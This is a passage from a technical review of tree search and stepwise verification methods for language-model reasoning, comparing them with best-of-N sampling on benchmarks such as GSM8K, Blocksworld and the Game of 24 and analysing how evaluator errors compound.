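Most of the searches used far more computation than their baselines. The beam search with a vote processed 550,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, 74 times as many as the vote over sampled programs. When Xie and colleagues compared methods at roughly equal token counts, using the open model Llama 2, theirs still scored higher on GSM8K, 46.1% to 41.8%, but slightly lower on both commonsense tests.

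The Blocksworld result is the most striking, because ten samples from the same model produced no correct six-step plan. Averaged over all plan lengths, RAP with this model solved 64% of the problems, compared with 48% for a single chain from the much stronger GPT-4. But unlike the chains, the search also had code that offered only legal moves and compared each predicted arrangement of the blocks with the goal. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the tree and how much from these two aids.

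The HumanEval lead over Reflexion is small, about three of the 164 problems.

### Search guided only by step probabilities

*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) makes search more efficient by eliminating evaluator calls. It adapts Levin Tree Search, a 2018 algorithm that explores a tree by following a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next moves. The language model serves as the policy.

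Each state has the cost d/π, where d is its depth and π is the product of the probabilities of the steps that lead to it.

1. Put the original problem in the frontier.
2. Remove the state with the lowest cost.
3. If it is a finished solution, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise, sample three next steps, discard duplicates and add the resulting states to the frontier.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

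The code must sample the steps independently. If the model wrote them as a list, as in the Game of 24 version of Tree of Thoughts, the probability of each item would depend on the items before it.

The cost keeps the search from committing to an early choice that was only slightly more likely than another. In the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, suppose the model gives 51% to the dead end 9 − 4 = 5 and 49% to 13 − 9 = 4. Their costs are 1/0.51 = 1.96 and 1/0.49 = 2.04, so the search extends the dead end first. If the model then divides its probability equally between two continuations, each has a cost of 2/0.255 = 7.84, so the search switches to 13 − 9 = 4. If the model next gives 90% to 10 − 4 = 6 and then 95% to 4 × 6 = 24, those states have costs of 4.54 and 7.16. Both are below 7.84, so the search finishes without returning to the dead end. A depth-first search that follows the most likely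 step would first explore everything below 9 − 4 = 5, or stop at the first wrong answer it found there.

Pendurkar and Sharon also prove that the search extends at most about c states before it reaches a finished solution, where c is the lowest cost of any finished solution in the sampled tree. Every state extended before that solution costs at most c, so its depth is at most c times its probability. The leaves of the tree formed by these states lie on separate branches, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and their depths to at most c. Every extended state except the root lies on a path to one of these leaves, so the number of extended states is also at most about c. The bound applies to reaching any finished solution, whether or not it is correct.

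For a four-step solution in which each step has a probability of 50%, c is 4/0.0625 = 64. With three samples per state, the search may generate up to 192 steps. Independent sampling would find the same solution in about 16 attempts on average, or about 64 steps. The search can finish well before its limit, but the guarantee alone does not ensure that it needs fewer steps than sampling.

The experiments used four small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three tasks: Blocksworld, PrOntoQA and sorting five numbers by swapping pairs. The budget was the number of steps generated, and a step counted twice if the model also had to evaluate it. For the comparison with depth-first search, Pendurkar and Sharon chose budgets just large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem. All the methods stopped at their first finished solution. These are the results for the largest model,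 Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Policy-guided search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 steps | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Blocksworld, 4 steps | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Blocksworld, 6 steps | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| Blocksworld, 12 steps | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 70.4% | 49.0% |
| Sorting | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Across all models and tasks, policy-guided search won 21 of the 28 comparisons and tied the other seven. The sorting task isolates the effect of search order, because neither method called an evaluator there and both used the same probabilities. Policy-guided search led by 3 to 5 points on that task with three models and tied when using the fourth, but the test had only 100 problems. The larger gains on other tasks may come less from the search order than from the computation saved by skipping the evaluator, or from the evaluator misleading depth-first search.

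Pendurkar and Sharon tested beam search only with a 3-billion-parameter model, over a range of budgets. With a beam of three, it matched policy-guided search on two-step Blocksworld problems, where accuracy levelled off at a budget of about 15 steps. It fell behind on harder problems because extending three states at every depth used up the budget. Depth-first search was slightly ahead at a budget of 15 on the four-step problems, since it reaches a finished answer sooner. They left out Monte Carlo tree search, which they considered too computationally demanding for such budgets, and did not compare against repeated sampling.

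### What a single wrong score does

| Procedure | What a score decides | A correct step scores too low | A wrong step scores too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first Tree of Thoughts | Which states survive at this depth | The branch is gone | It occupies a place until a later rating removes it |
| Stochastic beam search | The odds of survival at this and every later depth | The branch is probably gone | It keeps its advantage to the end |
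| Monte Carlo tree search | Where the next visit goes | The search can return later | It attracts visits until results lower its value |
| Policy-guided search | The order of exploration | The branch waits in the frontier | The search may stop there with a wrong answer |

Beam search depends most heavily on individual scores. Randomness gives a low-scoring step some chance of survival, but the low score still counts against every solution that includes the step. If a correct step should get C = 0.81 but gets 0.04, its contribution falls from 0.9√P to 0.2√P, and the whole solution scores 4.5 times too low at every later depth. Xie and colleagues found errors in both directions. One program computed the right length of yarn but scored low, apparently because of its variable names. A chain about whether the goddess Freya combines Athena and Aphrodite scored high because it sounded logical. Its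 answer was no, on the grounds that Freya is Norse and the others are Greek, but the answer in the key was yes.

Monte Carlo tree search can reduce the effect of a bad score by averaging it with rollout results. In LATS, the model's first score counts as one visit, so after nine rollouts it has a tenth of the weight in the average. The benefit depends on the backup rule, which determines how rollout results update a state's value. If a state wrongly gets 0.9 and its next four rollouts each return 0.2, the average falls to 0.34, but the maximum stays at 0.9. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues recommends using the maximum when a reliable pass-or-fail check exists, as in programming, and the average when rewards are noisy.

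Later rewards can dilute an early scoring error only if they contain new evidence. The HotPotQA oracle provided some. On GSM8K, every reward in RAP came from the model that wrote the steps. If that model consistently gives a false step a high score, more visits repeat the mistake, and the search may return the path because of its high score.

In policy-guided search, giving a correct step a probability of 1% instead of 50% multiplies the cost assigned to everything below it by 50. The branch stays in the frontier, but a search limited to a few dozen steps will rarely reach it. Pendurkar and Sharon varied how strongly the search relied on the probabilities by changing the temperature in the cost formula, without changing how the model wrote its steps. On four-step Blocksworld problems, a temperature of 0.01 made the search commit to the most likely path, and it solved 4.5% of the problems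 within 5 seconds and about 8.5% within 20. Temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 solved fewer problems within 5 seconds (3.5% to 3.8%) but more within 20 (10.5% to 12%). At 2.0, the search almost ignored the probabilities and solved only about 2% within 20 seconds, so on this task relying on them too little did more harm than relying on them too much.

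## When stepwise search can find solutions the model rarely samples

The tree search RAP solved six-step Blocksworld problems on which ten samples from the same model never succeeded. Hand-written code helped RAP, but such gaps can also arise because a model may write each correct step fairly often and still almost never write all of them in a row. Choosing among candidates after every step can then work far better than choosing among finished solutions, as long as the choices are good.

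### Measuring selection in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring an optimization process by how small a target it hits. The target is the set of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and the measure is the base-2 logarithm of one over that set's share of all possible outcomes. The second best of eight outcomes is in the top quarter, which is 2 bits, and each further bit halves the size of the target.

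*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of outcomes with a default probability distribution, so that 2 bits means the default had a one-in-four chance of doing as well. For a search wrapper, the natural default is a single sample from the proposer, so the bits measure how much selection raises the probability of a solution above the model's chance in one try.

N independent samples are at most N times as likely as one sample to include a solution of any given kind. Best-of-N can therefore multiply its probability by at most N, which is log₂ N bits, and doubling the number of samples adds at most one bit. (A single draw can land higher by luck, but the method doesn't make that more likely.)

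The average gain is smaller. It is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under best-of-N and under the plain model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N in natural units, or about 0.92 bits for N = 4. If half of all samples already get the top score, selection can't provide more than 1 bit, however many samples are drawn.

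Suppose a solution has T steps and the wrapper picks the best of b candidates at each one. Each choice can multiply the probability of the right step by up to b, so the T choices together can provide up to T log₂ b bits. With ten steps and four candidates per step, that is up to 20 bits, or a factor of about a million. The search generates 40 steps, as much text as four complete solutions, but picking the best of four complete solutions would provide at most 2 bits.

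Search approaches the full 20-bit gain, a millionfold increase in the chance of success, only when every correct step is rare, and success is then still very unlikely. Search is more useful when, for example, each correct step has a probability of one half. At least one of four candidates is then correct 94% of the time, and this happens at all ten steps 52% of the time. Four complete samples include a correct solution only 0.4% of the time.

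All these figures assume that the evaluator always recognises the right step. They also leave out the number of ratings, which is 40 in the stepwise search and four in best-of-4. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure ignores the number of trials. This objection is fair when comparing search methods, and a figure in bits means little without the number of ratings used.

### What a perfect step checker saves

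*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) works out the saving in a very simple case. A model writes D binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the only correct string is all zeros.

- Rejection sampling writes complete strings until one passes the check. This takes 2^D strings on average and D calls to the model per string, for a total of D × 2^D calls.
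- Tokenwise rejection sampling checks each digit as soon as the model writes it and redraws until the verifier accepts. This takes two calls per digit, for a total of 2D.

For ten digits, the totals are 10,240 calls and 20 calls.

The verifier in this result accepts an unfinished string exactly when some continuation would make it correct. Such a verifier can be hard to build. Botta and colleagues also consider the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice only requires adding up the numbers, but finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. With a perfect step verifier, a program could solve the problem easily by going down the list and using the verifier to decide whether to include each number. Building the verifier must therefore be as hard as solving the problem.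 The search makes fewer calls to the proposer because the evaluator handles the difficult part.

Another of their constructions shows that even this verifier can be useless. The task is to write a string with an even number of 1s. The model chooses every digit but the last at random, then adds a last digit that makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret sequence. Every unfinished string passes the verifier because some last digit would make the number even, but the model writes that digit only after the secret sequence. Botta and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs a number of calls that grows exponentially with the length of the string. A useful evaluator therefore has to judge whether this particular proposer can finish a partial solution, rather than whether a valid completion exists.

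### Errors compound with depth

Real evaluators make mistakes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for a step verifier that sometimes accepts wrong steps and rejects right ones. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong digits and rejects 10% of right ones in the task with ten binary digits. Out of 100 proposed digits, 50 are right and 50 are wrong, so it accepts 45 right ones and 5 wrong ones. An accepted digit is therefore right 90% of the time, and all ten are right with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

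The table applies the formula to other error rates. The last column assumes that a perfect goal test checks the finished string and that the code restarts after each failure.

| Verifier's error rate | All ten digits right | Bits gained over one sample | Average calls to the model until success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 35% | 8.5 | 57 |
| 20% | 11% | 6.8 | 186 |
| 40% | 0.6% | 2.6 | about 3,300 |
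| 50% | 0.1% | 0 | 20,480 |

These errors matter much less when the system has a goal test. With that test, an evaluator that is wrong 40% of the time still cuts the number of calls to a third of the 10,240 that rejection sampling needs. If there is no goal test, the system returns a wrong string 65% of the time even when the evaluator is right on about nine steps in ten. An evaluator that guesses at random is worse than none, because the code generates twice as many digits without gaining any information.

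Almost all the loss in success rate comes from accepting wrong steps. In the 10% case, a verifier that never rejected a right digit would raise the success rate only from 35% to 39%, while one that never accepted a wrong digit would raise it to 100%, because a wrongly rejected digit only requires another draw. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) draws the same distinction for verifiers of written reasoning, where rejecting a correct beginning can lead to a needless "I don't know" and accepting a faulty one can lead to a wrong answer. Wrong rejections matter more in a beam search, which doesn't go back to a branch it has dropped.

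Checking each step more than once helps if the checks make independent mistakes. When two checks must both accept a digit, the share of wrong digits among those accepted falls from 10% to 1.2%, and the chance of getting ten right digits rises to 88%. The model then has to write 2.4 digits per position instead of 2. But if the evaluator makes the same mistake about the same step every time, a second check adds no information.

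Zhao and colleagues also measured how errors compound in a current model, GPT-6 Astra. They gave it chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each using the result of the one before. From an error rate of 4.9% per step, they predicted that 45% of the chains would be correct, and 51 out of 100 were. They then checked the result after every fourth step, with some help from a program, and sent the model back to the last good result whenever a check failed. With these checks, only one chain in 100 failed, and the process took the equivalent of about 25 model calls instead of 16. The single error rate is a simplification, because the model's error rate varied sharply from one state to another.

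### Coverage of whole solutions and of single steps

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the advantage of stepwise search with two numbers that each compare the model with a target distribution. If solutions are either right or wrong, the target is the model's own distribution restricted to the right ones.

```
sequence-level coverage =
    the largest value of  target(y) / model(y)
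    over all complete solutions y

action-level coverage =
    the largest value of  target(s | x) / model(s | x)
    over all partial solutions x and next steps s
```

For a right-or-wrong goal, sequence-level coverage is one over the probability that a single sample is correct. The compute needed to sample complete solutions grows with this number. The compute needed for stepwise sampling with an exact evaluator grows with action-level coverage multiplied by the number of steps. In the task with ten binary digits, sequence-level coverage is 1,024 and action-level coverage is 2. Adding ten more digits raises sequence-level coverage to about a million but leaves action-level coverage at 2.

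Here, an exact evaluator gives the true value of a partial solution, which is the average final reward if the plain model completes it. The code draws each next step with probability proportional to the model's probability for that step times the value of the resulting partial solution. With exact values, this reproduces the target distribution.

Small errors in the evaluator's values can make the search's outputs unrepresentative of the model's correct outputs, even when every output is correct. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a string is correct if it has no c. The evaluator is exact except that it overrates every partial string ending in a by a small percentage. If that is 10%, the search picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice over ten letters, but a string of 1,000 letters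 has 524 a's on average, while the model's correct strings average 500 and typically vary by only about 16.

Their second example is closer to a failure of search. The goal favours strings with many 1s, and with an exact evaluator the code would choose 1 about 73% of the time. But the evaluator's scores lag one step behind, so two strings that differ only in their last digit get the same score. The code then chooses between them at random, and the search does no better than the plain model. The scores still contain useful information about the previous choice, but the code can't use it because it can't go back and change that choice.

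Exact values can also mislead a search. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a task in which, for strings of 20 binary digits, a string that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512, while a string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its second half is all zeros and nothing otherwise. A model that writes digits at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of filling the second half with zeros, so the exact value is 1/512 after an opening 1 and 1/1,024 after an opening 0. Beam search keeps the strings that start with 1, unless the beam is hundreds of states wide, and earns only 1/512. Sampling steps in proportion to their value picks 0 first a third of the time, after which the evaluator guides the search to the full reward.

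The values describe what would happen if the plain model finished the string, but the search will finish it instead. A wrapper that prompts the model to estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed can undervalue a hard opening for the same reason.

### Backtracking at random

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy for wrong scores is an algorithm called VGB, which sometimes deletes the latest step. It adapts a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for a different sampling problem. From any unfinished solution, it works like this:

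1. Give each possible next step a weight equal to the model's probability for that step times the evaluator's score for the result.
2. Give the option of deleting the latest step a weight equal to the score of the current partial solution.
3. Choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. Repeat until the solution is complete.

When the scores are exact, the forward weights add up to the current score, so the search goes back half the time. Suppose a partial solution has a true value of 0.5 but the evaluator gives it 0.8. If the later scores are exact, the forward weights still add up to 0.5, and the probability of going back rises to 0.8/1.3, or 62%. The search therefore enters this overrated branch too often but also leaves it too often. If the evaluator gives the partial solution 0.2 instead, the probability of going back falls to 29%.

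Over a long run these two effects cancel exactly, because the same score determines the weight for entering a branch and the weight for leaving it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the scores of complete solutions are exact, the walk ends up visiting those solutions in the target proportions despite errors along the way. (The version they analyse also pauses at random and runs for a fixed number of moves. In their experiments, the code stops at the first complete solution, which is faster but may bias the result.)

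Inaccurate scores still slow the search. If every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the number of moves grows with the square of the solution's length and the fourth power of 1 + ε. Scores that are off by a factor of 2 could therefore make the guaranteed number of moves 16 times larger. The walk also often stops at an unfinished solution and has to run again, so the total computation grows roughly with the cube of the length. This is much less than exponential growth would require, but much more than the 2D calls of a search with a perfect verifier. The guarantee doesn't cover an evaluator that gives a good score to a dead end, which is the kind of mistake that did the most damage in the task with ten binary digits.

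*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the method to continuous outputs and gives an idea of how many samples it needs. In a two-dimensional test with a badly wrong evaluator, the distance between the samples and the target fell from 2.78 with 512 finished samples to 1.07 with 32,768. With an exact evaluator, the distance was 1.00.

### Experiments with backtracking

Botta and colleagues tested a simpler form of backtracking. When a trained verifier rejects the text, the code deletes a fixed number of tokens and has the model rewrite them using its most likely choices. The code can do this only a few times per solution.

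In the first experiment, a small transformer completed strings of brackets such as "[()]". The prompts contained many square brackets, which were uncommon in the training data. Across 10,000 prompts, backtracking up to four times reduced errors from 462 to 200. When the baseline already cut off unlikely tokens, backtracking reduced errors from 240 to 179. The verifier was a single linear layer applied to the model's internal activations and trained on only 792 strings.

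The same experiment showed that a search may need to go back several tokens. Botta and colleagues collected prompts that ended just before a mistake the model had made. Continuing from there gave a correct string 33% of the time. Deleting one token first raised this to 37%, and deleting eight raised it to 79%. Apparently, the model had made a correct string less likely well before it wrote anything invalid. A verifier that detects only definite errors would therefore flag the problem too late for a search that redraws one token at a time.

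The second experiment was more realistic. CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, wrote test cases for a short Python function, and the score was the number of distinct correct cases as a percentage of the number requested.

| Method | Distinct correct test cases |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 66.0% |
| Backtracking with a random verifier | 66.3% |
| Best of 2 candidates for each line | 68.4% |
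| Best of 8 candidates for each line | 55.9% |
| Backtracking with the trained verifier | 71.4% |
| Backtracking with a perfect rule-based verifier | 71.9% |

The gain over plain sampling is 5.4 percentage points, but the standard error of the baseline alone is 4.2, so this comparison is weak evidence. The difference was larger, 63.9% versus 50.4%, when the sampler did not cut off unlikely tokens. Best-of-8 may have done badly because always taking the top-scoring line leads to duplicates.

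A perfect verifier was only half a point better than the trained one. Botta and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama itself limited the results. Yao and colleagues reached the same conclusion about GPT-4 in the Game of 24.

Rohatgi and colleagues mostly measured whether VGB produced the right mix of correct outputs. In the task with the letters a, b and c, it stayed closer to the target distribution than forward-only sampling, and its advantage grew with length. On a bracket task where each method made about the same number of model calls, no setting of the stepwise baselines beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. When a small language model wrote Python test cases, the error in the length distribution fell from 92 to 70, but the variety of data types and the number of distinct cases hardly changed.

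Only one of the experiments by Rohatgi and colleagues directly tested whether backtracking finds a solution faster. They designed a task in which the evaluator could learn accurate scores at some positions but not at others, so that useful feedback came late. VGB, their backtracking method, found a correct string in less time than forward-only sampling, and the difference grew for longer strings. They acknowledge that VGB needed more computation than the alternatives in most of the other tasks.

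### Common, rare and missing steps

We can't tell from a low success rate whether search will help. A model that solves a ten-step problem once in 1,024 attempts could have a 50% chance of getting each step right, or it could get nine steps right nearly every time and almost never write the tenth. The table compares two ways of writing 40 steps, both with a perfect evaluator.

| Correct steps | Sequence-level coverage | Action-level coverage | Success with four complete samples | Success with four candidates per step |
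|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten have probability 1/2 | 1,024 | 2 | 0.4% | 52% |
| Nine are certain, one has probability 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Nine are certain, one has probability 0 | infinite | infinite | 0% | 0% |

Stepwise search helps much more when every step is common but the whole solution is rare than when one step is itself rare. In the case where all the steps are common, it reduces the number of steps generated 512-fold compared with sampling complete solutions. When one step is rare, search mostly just avoids rewriting the easy steps. Redrawing only the rare step until the evaluator accepts it takes 1,033 steps on average, compared with 10,240 for complete samples, which is about a tenfold reduction. If the proposer never writes a necessary step, search cannot find the solution even with a perfect evaluator.

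*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models leave out valid options, using problems with many correct answers, all known in advance. For example, a model sees which parts of a system change when someone disturbs one part, and proposes causal graphs that would explain the results. The paper measured validity, the share of proposals that fit the observations, and recovery, the share of all valid answers that the model found. It tested complete answers, but the same measures apply to the possible next steps at one node of a tree.

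An answer with a small probability ε takes about 1/ε samples to find. If a model puts 99% of its probability on ten answers, 100 samples will contain at most 11 different answers on average, however many valid ones exist.

On causal problems with 160 valid answers, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 was valid, but the models found only 58% to 72% of the answers in 160 tries. On a 3D block-stacking task with 125 valid answers, they found 65% to 79%. A sampler equally likely to give each of the 160 answers would find only 63% of them in 160 independent draws, because some draws would repeat earlier ones. The models should have done better, since their prompts included their earlier proposals, but these figures alone don't show that the models avoided large parts of the space.

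The results on logical formulas are better evidence. The models had to propose formulas that could explain how two parents' traits determine a trait in their offspring. In one comparison of seven models, GPT-5 found 61% of the valid formulas with up to three operators, and the other six found between 2% and 59%. None of the seven found any valid formula with more than three operators.

Drawing more samples did little to improve recovery. On the hardest version of the formula task, tripling the number of samples raised Claude Opus 4's recovery by 2 percentage points and lowered GPT-4o's by 1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10. A sampler that gave every answer equal probability would have improved from 63% to 95% with the same increase in the number of samples. Repetition was part of the problem, but many of the proposals on this task were also invalid. Changing the sampling temperature did not reliably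 help either.

Changing the prompt worked better for the complex formulas. Chen, Lin and colleagues asked for formulas with exactly one operator, then exactly two, and so on. Grok-4's recovery of complex formulas rose from 0% to 17%, and that of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3.3 rose to 3%. The other three models still found none. The percentages fit a set of 49 simple and 29 complex formulas, so Grok-4 found five complex ones and the models at 3% found one each. However, GPT-5's recovery of simple formulas fell by 14 percentage points because it now used part of its budget on other formulas.

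The five formulas that Grok-4 found looked like missing answers under the original prompt, but a finite number of samples can't distinguish a missing answer from a rare one. If a model draws 78 samples, one for each formula, and none is complex, the combined probability of all the complex formulas could still be as high as 4%. Either way, a better evaluator would not have helped with the original samples, because they contained no complex formula to choose.

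## Measured comparisons of tree search with repeated sampling

Tree search has an advantage on problems where every correct step is common, but not on problems where one step is rare. To find out which case real problems resemble, researchers have run tree search and repeated sampling on the same mathematics problems, database queries and puzzles. Their results conflict, partly because the comparisons controlled for different things.

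### What a comparison has to hold equal

Counting only the proposer's tokens favours tree search, because tree search calls the evaluator much more often. On a ten-step problem, best-of-8 and a beam search that generates eight candidates at each depth both produce 80 steps, but best-of-8 needs eight ratings and the beam search needs 80.

Two methods that use the same number of tokens can also take different amounts of time. Independent samples can all run at once, but a search has to score one depth before starting the next. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Lengthening a single chain of thought used tokens more efficiently than a majority vote over several chains, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

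Finally, both methods need the same rule for choosing the answer. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) sampled eight solutions per problem, scored every step, and combined the scores in several ways. Choosing the solution whose last step scored highest gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Choosing the one with the highest sum of scores gave 67.6%, probably because a sum favours solutions with more steps. This 5-point difference is larger than the gap between sampling and the better searches in the same study.

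Weighting a majority vote by confidence seems to matter much less. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven weighting rules with eight models on five benchmarks. No rule was significantly better than a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, compared tree search with re-ranking, another name for best-of-N, using five samples. CodeLlama 13B proposed the candidates, writing SQL database queries for two tests, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for a third, GSM8K.

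The first experiments used simulated evaluators with a chosen accuracy. The code computed the correct score from the answer key and returned it with a fixed probability, such as 80%, and otherwise returned one minus that score. Re-ranking improved steadily as accuracy increased. Tree search did worse than re-ranking at 80% accuracy or below, but it improved sharply at 90% and began to outperform re-ranking.

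The design of the search helps explain why evaluator errors did so much harm. To rate a step, the code has the model write complete programs that begin with that step, and it keeps the highest score among them. If all five programs written from a step are wrong, an evaluator with 80% accuracy will still give at least one of them a high score 67% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy will do so 41% of the time. This can happen at every step of the search but only once in re-ranking.

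Writing all these programs also made tree search 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking. Chen and colleagues had tried rating unfinished programs directly, but the models did this poorly. Search did worse than re-ranking below 80%, despite using far more computation. It did better above 90%, but the re-ranking baseline drew only five samples and could have drawn many more in the same time.

They then measured how often real models gave a correct program a higher score than a wrong one:

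| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| CodeLlama 13B, fine-tuned as an evaluator | 69.7% | 62.1% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama 13B, shown the program's output | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown the program's output | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

In the last two rows, the code also gave a score of zero to any program that failed to run. This helped a great deal with SQL, where CodeLlama had often ranked queries that did not run above ones that did.

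Tree search was not worthwhile even with an evaluator that was about 90% accurate. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the evaluator and program outputs available to it, re-ranking solved 67.0% of the Spider problems and tree search 66.0%. On Bird, re-ranking solved 22.3% and tree search 22.7%. One likely reason is that the simulated errors were random, while a real evaluator tends to repeat the same mistake on similar programs. Chen and colleagues also examined 61 problems that, with their strongest evaluators, re-ranking solved and tree search did not. In 35 of them the evaluator scored a wrong program above a correct one, and in the other 26 the search stopped before it found a correct program.

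These models all came out in 2023, so the accuracies are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4 Turbo was already above the threshold on GSM8K, but it was too expensive for the full search experiments. The threshold is also uncertain, because even with a perfect evaluator, tree search was significantly better than re-ranking only on Spider (76.2% versus 71.0%). Its lead on Bird and GSM8K could have been due to chance. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless lists 90% accuracy as a general requirement for Monte Carlo tree search.

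### A trained evaluator on 23 mathematics benchmarks

Cinquin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Their proposer was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics, and their evaluator was a process reward model from the same family, trained to score the steps of a solution. The benchmarks ranged from school problems to the AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students.

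| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated, relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 | 79.8% | 1 |
| Best-of-8, by score of the last step | 72.7% | 1 |
| Beam search, keeping four states | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Greedy search, best of six candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 71.4% | 1 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

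Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they used 2.6 and 11 times as many tokens, respectively. Only greedy search used fewer tokens than best-of-8, and it scored about a point lower.

Greedy best-first search did so badly mainly because it reached a final answer only about half of the time. It always extends the highest-scoring state, so if scores tend to fall as a solution gets longer, it keeps returning to short partial solutions. Multiplying the score by a factor that favoured deeper states raised accuracy only to 48.1%.

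One odd result lowers the average for Monte Carlo tree search. On the science and mathematics part of the MMLU exam questions, it scored 31.7%, while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that benchmark, the averages would be 73.0% for Monte Carlo tree search and 72.6% for best-of-8, a gain of only 0.4 percentage points for 11 times the tokens.

Search looked better on the hardest problems. Monte Carlo tree search solved 15 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and best-of-8 solved 9. At least one of the eight samples was correct on 13 problems (pass@8), so the search found answers that eight independent samples had missed. However, repeated sampling could have drawn almost 90 solutions per problem with the search's token budget, and pass@90 might well have been higher.

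The 7-point gap between best-of-8 and pass@8 shows that the model often wrote a correct solution that the evaluator did not choose. Greedy search did not improve with more candidates per step, scoring 71.6% with six and 71.2% with 20. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that kept sampling next steps until the expected improvement in the score no longer justified the extra computation, but it reached 71.4% at best.

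The correlation between a step's score and whether the solution ended in the right answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N can rely on the late scores, which are more informative, but beam search has to discard states using the early ones. Monte Carlo tree search, which had the best average rank among the searches, used only the scores of finished solutions.

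Cinquin and colleagues attribute the decline to the reward model's training, which may not have taught it which early steps contributed to a success. Even a perfect reward model's scores would decline somewhat in accuracy at early steps, because the outcome still depends on much that the language model has not yet written. The solutions averaged 9.7 steps, so the measurements ten steps from the end also come only from longer solutions, which are probably harder to judge. The reward model's scores also correlated better with correctness on GSM8K and MATH, whose problems were included in its training data, than on the other benchmarks.

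### Using a larger budget without wasting it

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that a larger search can do worse than a smaller one. Their search was modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. It used a value network, trained to predict success from a partial solution, instead of rollouts. The proposer was Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, which they fine-tuned on each task.

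In the trees behind wrong answers, most visits had gone to a few steps. The search commits to a next step largely by its number of visits, so it tends to miss a better step that it has seldom visited. A larger budget made the imbalance worse.

Their version, ReSCALE, divides the budget differently when it chooses a next step:

1. Add random noise to the log-probability of each candidate step and keep the candidates with the highest totals. Noise from the Gumbel distribution makes this equivalent to drawing different steps at random, with likely steps favoured.
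2. Divide the simulations into rounds, and within each round split them equally among the remaining candidates.
3. After each round, drop the lower-scoring half.
4. Commit to the last candidate left.

Sequential halving tries every candidate before giving most of the simulations to the leaders. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, the best four get two each in the second, and the best two get four each in the third.

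| Task | Tokens | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 to 2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | 6,000 to 8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 16,000 to 18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24 | 200 to 2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24 | 4,000 to 6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

In a separate test on GSM8K, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy from 60.1% by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7 points.

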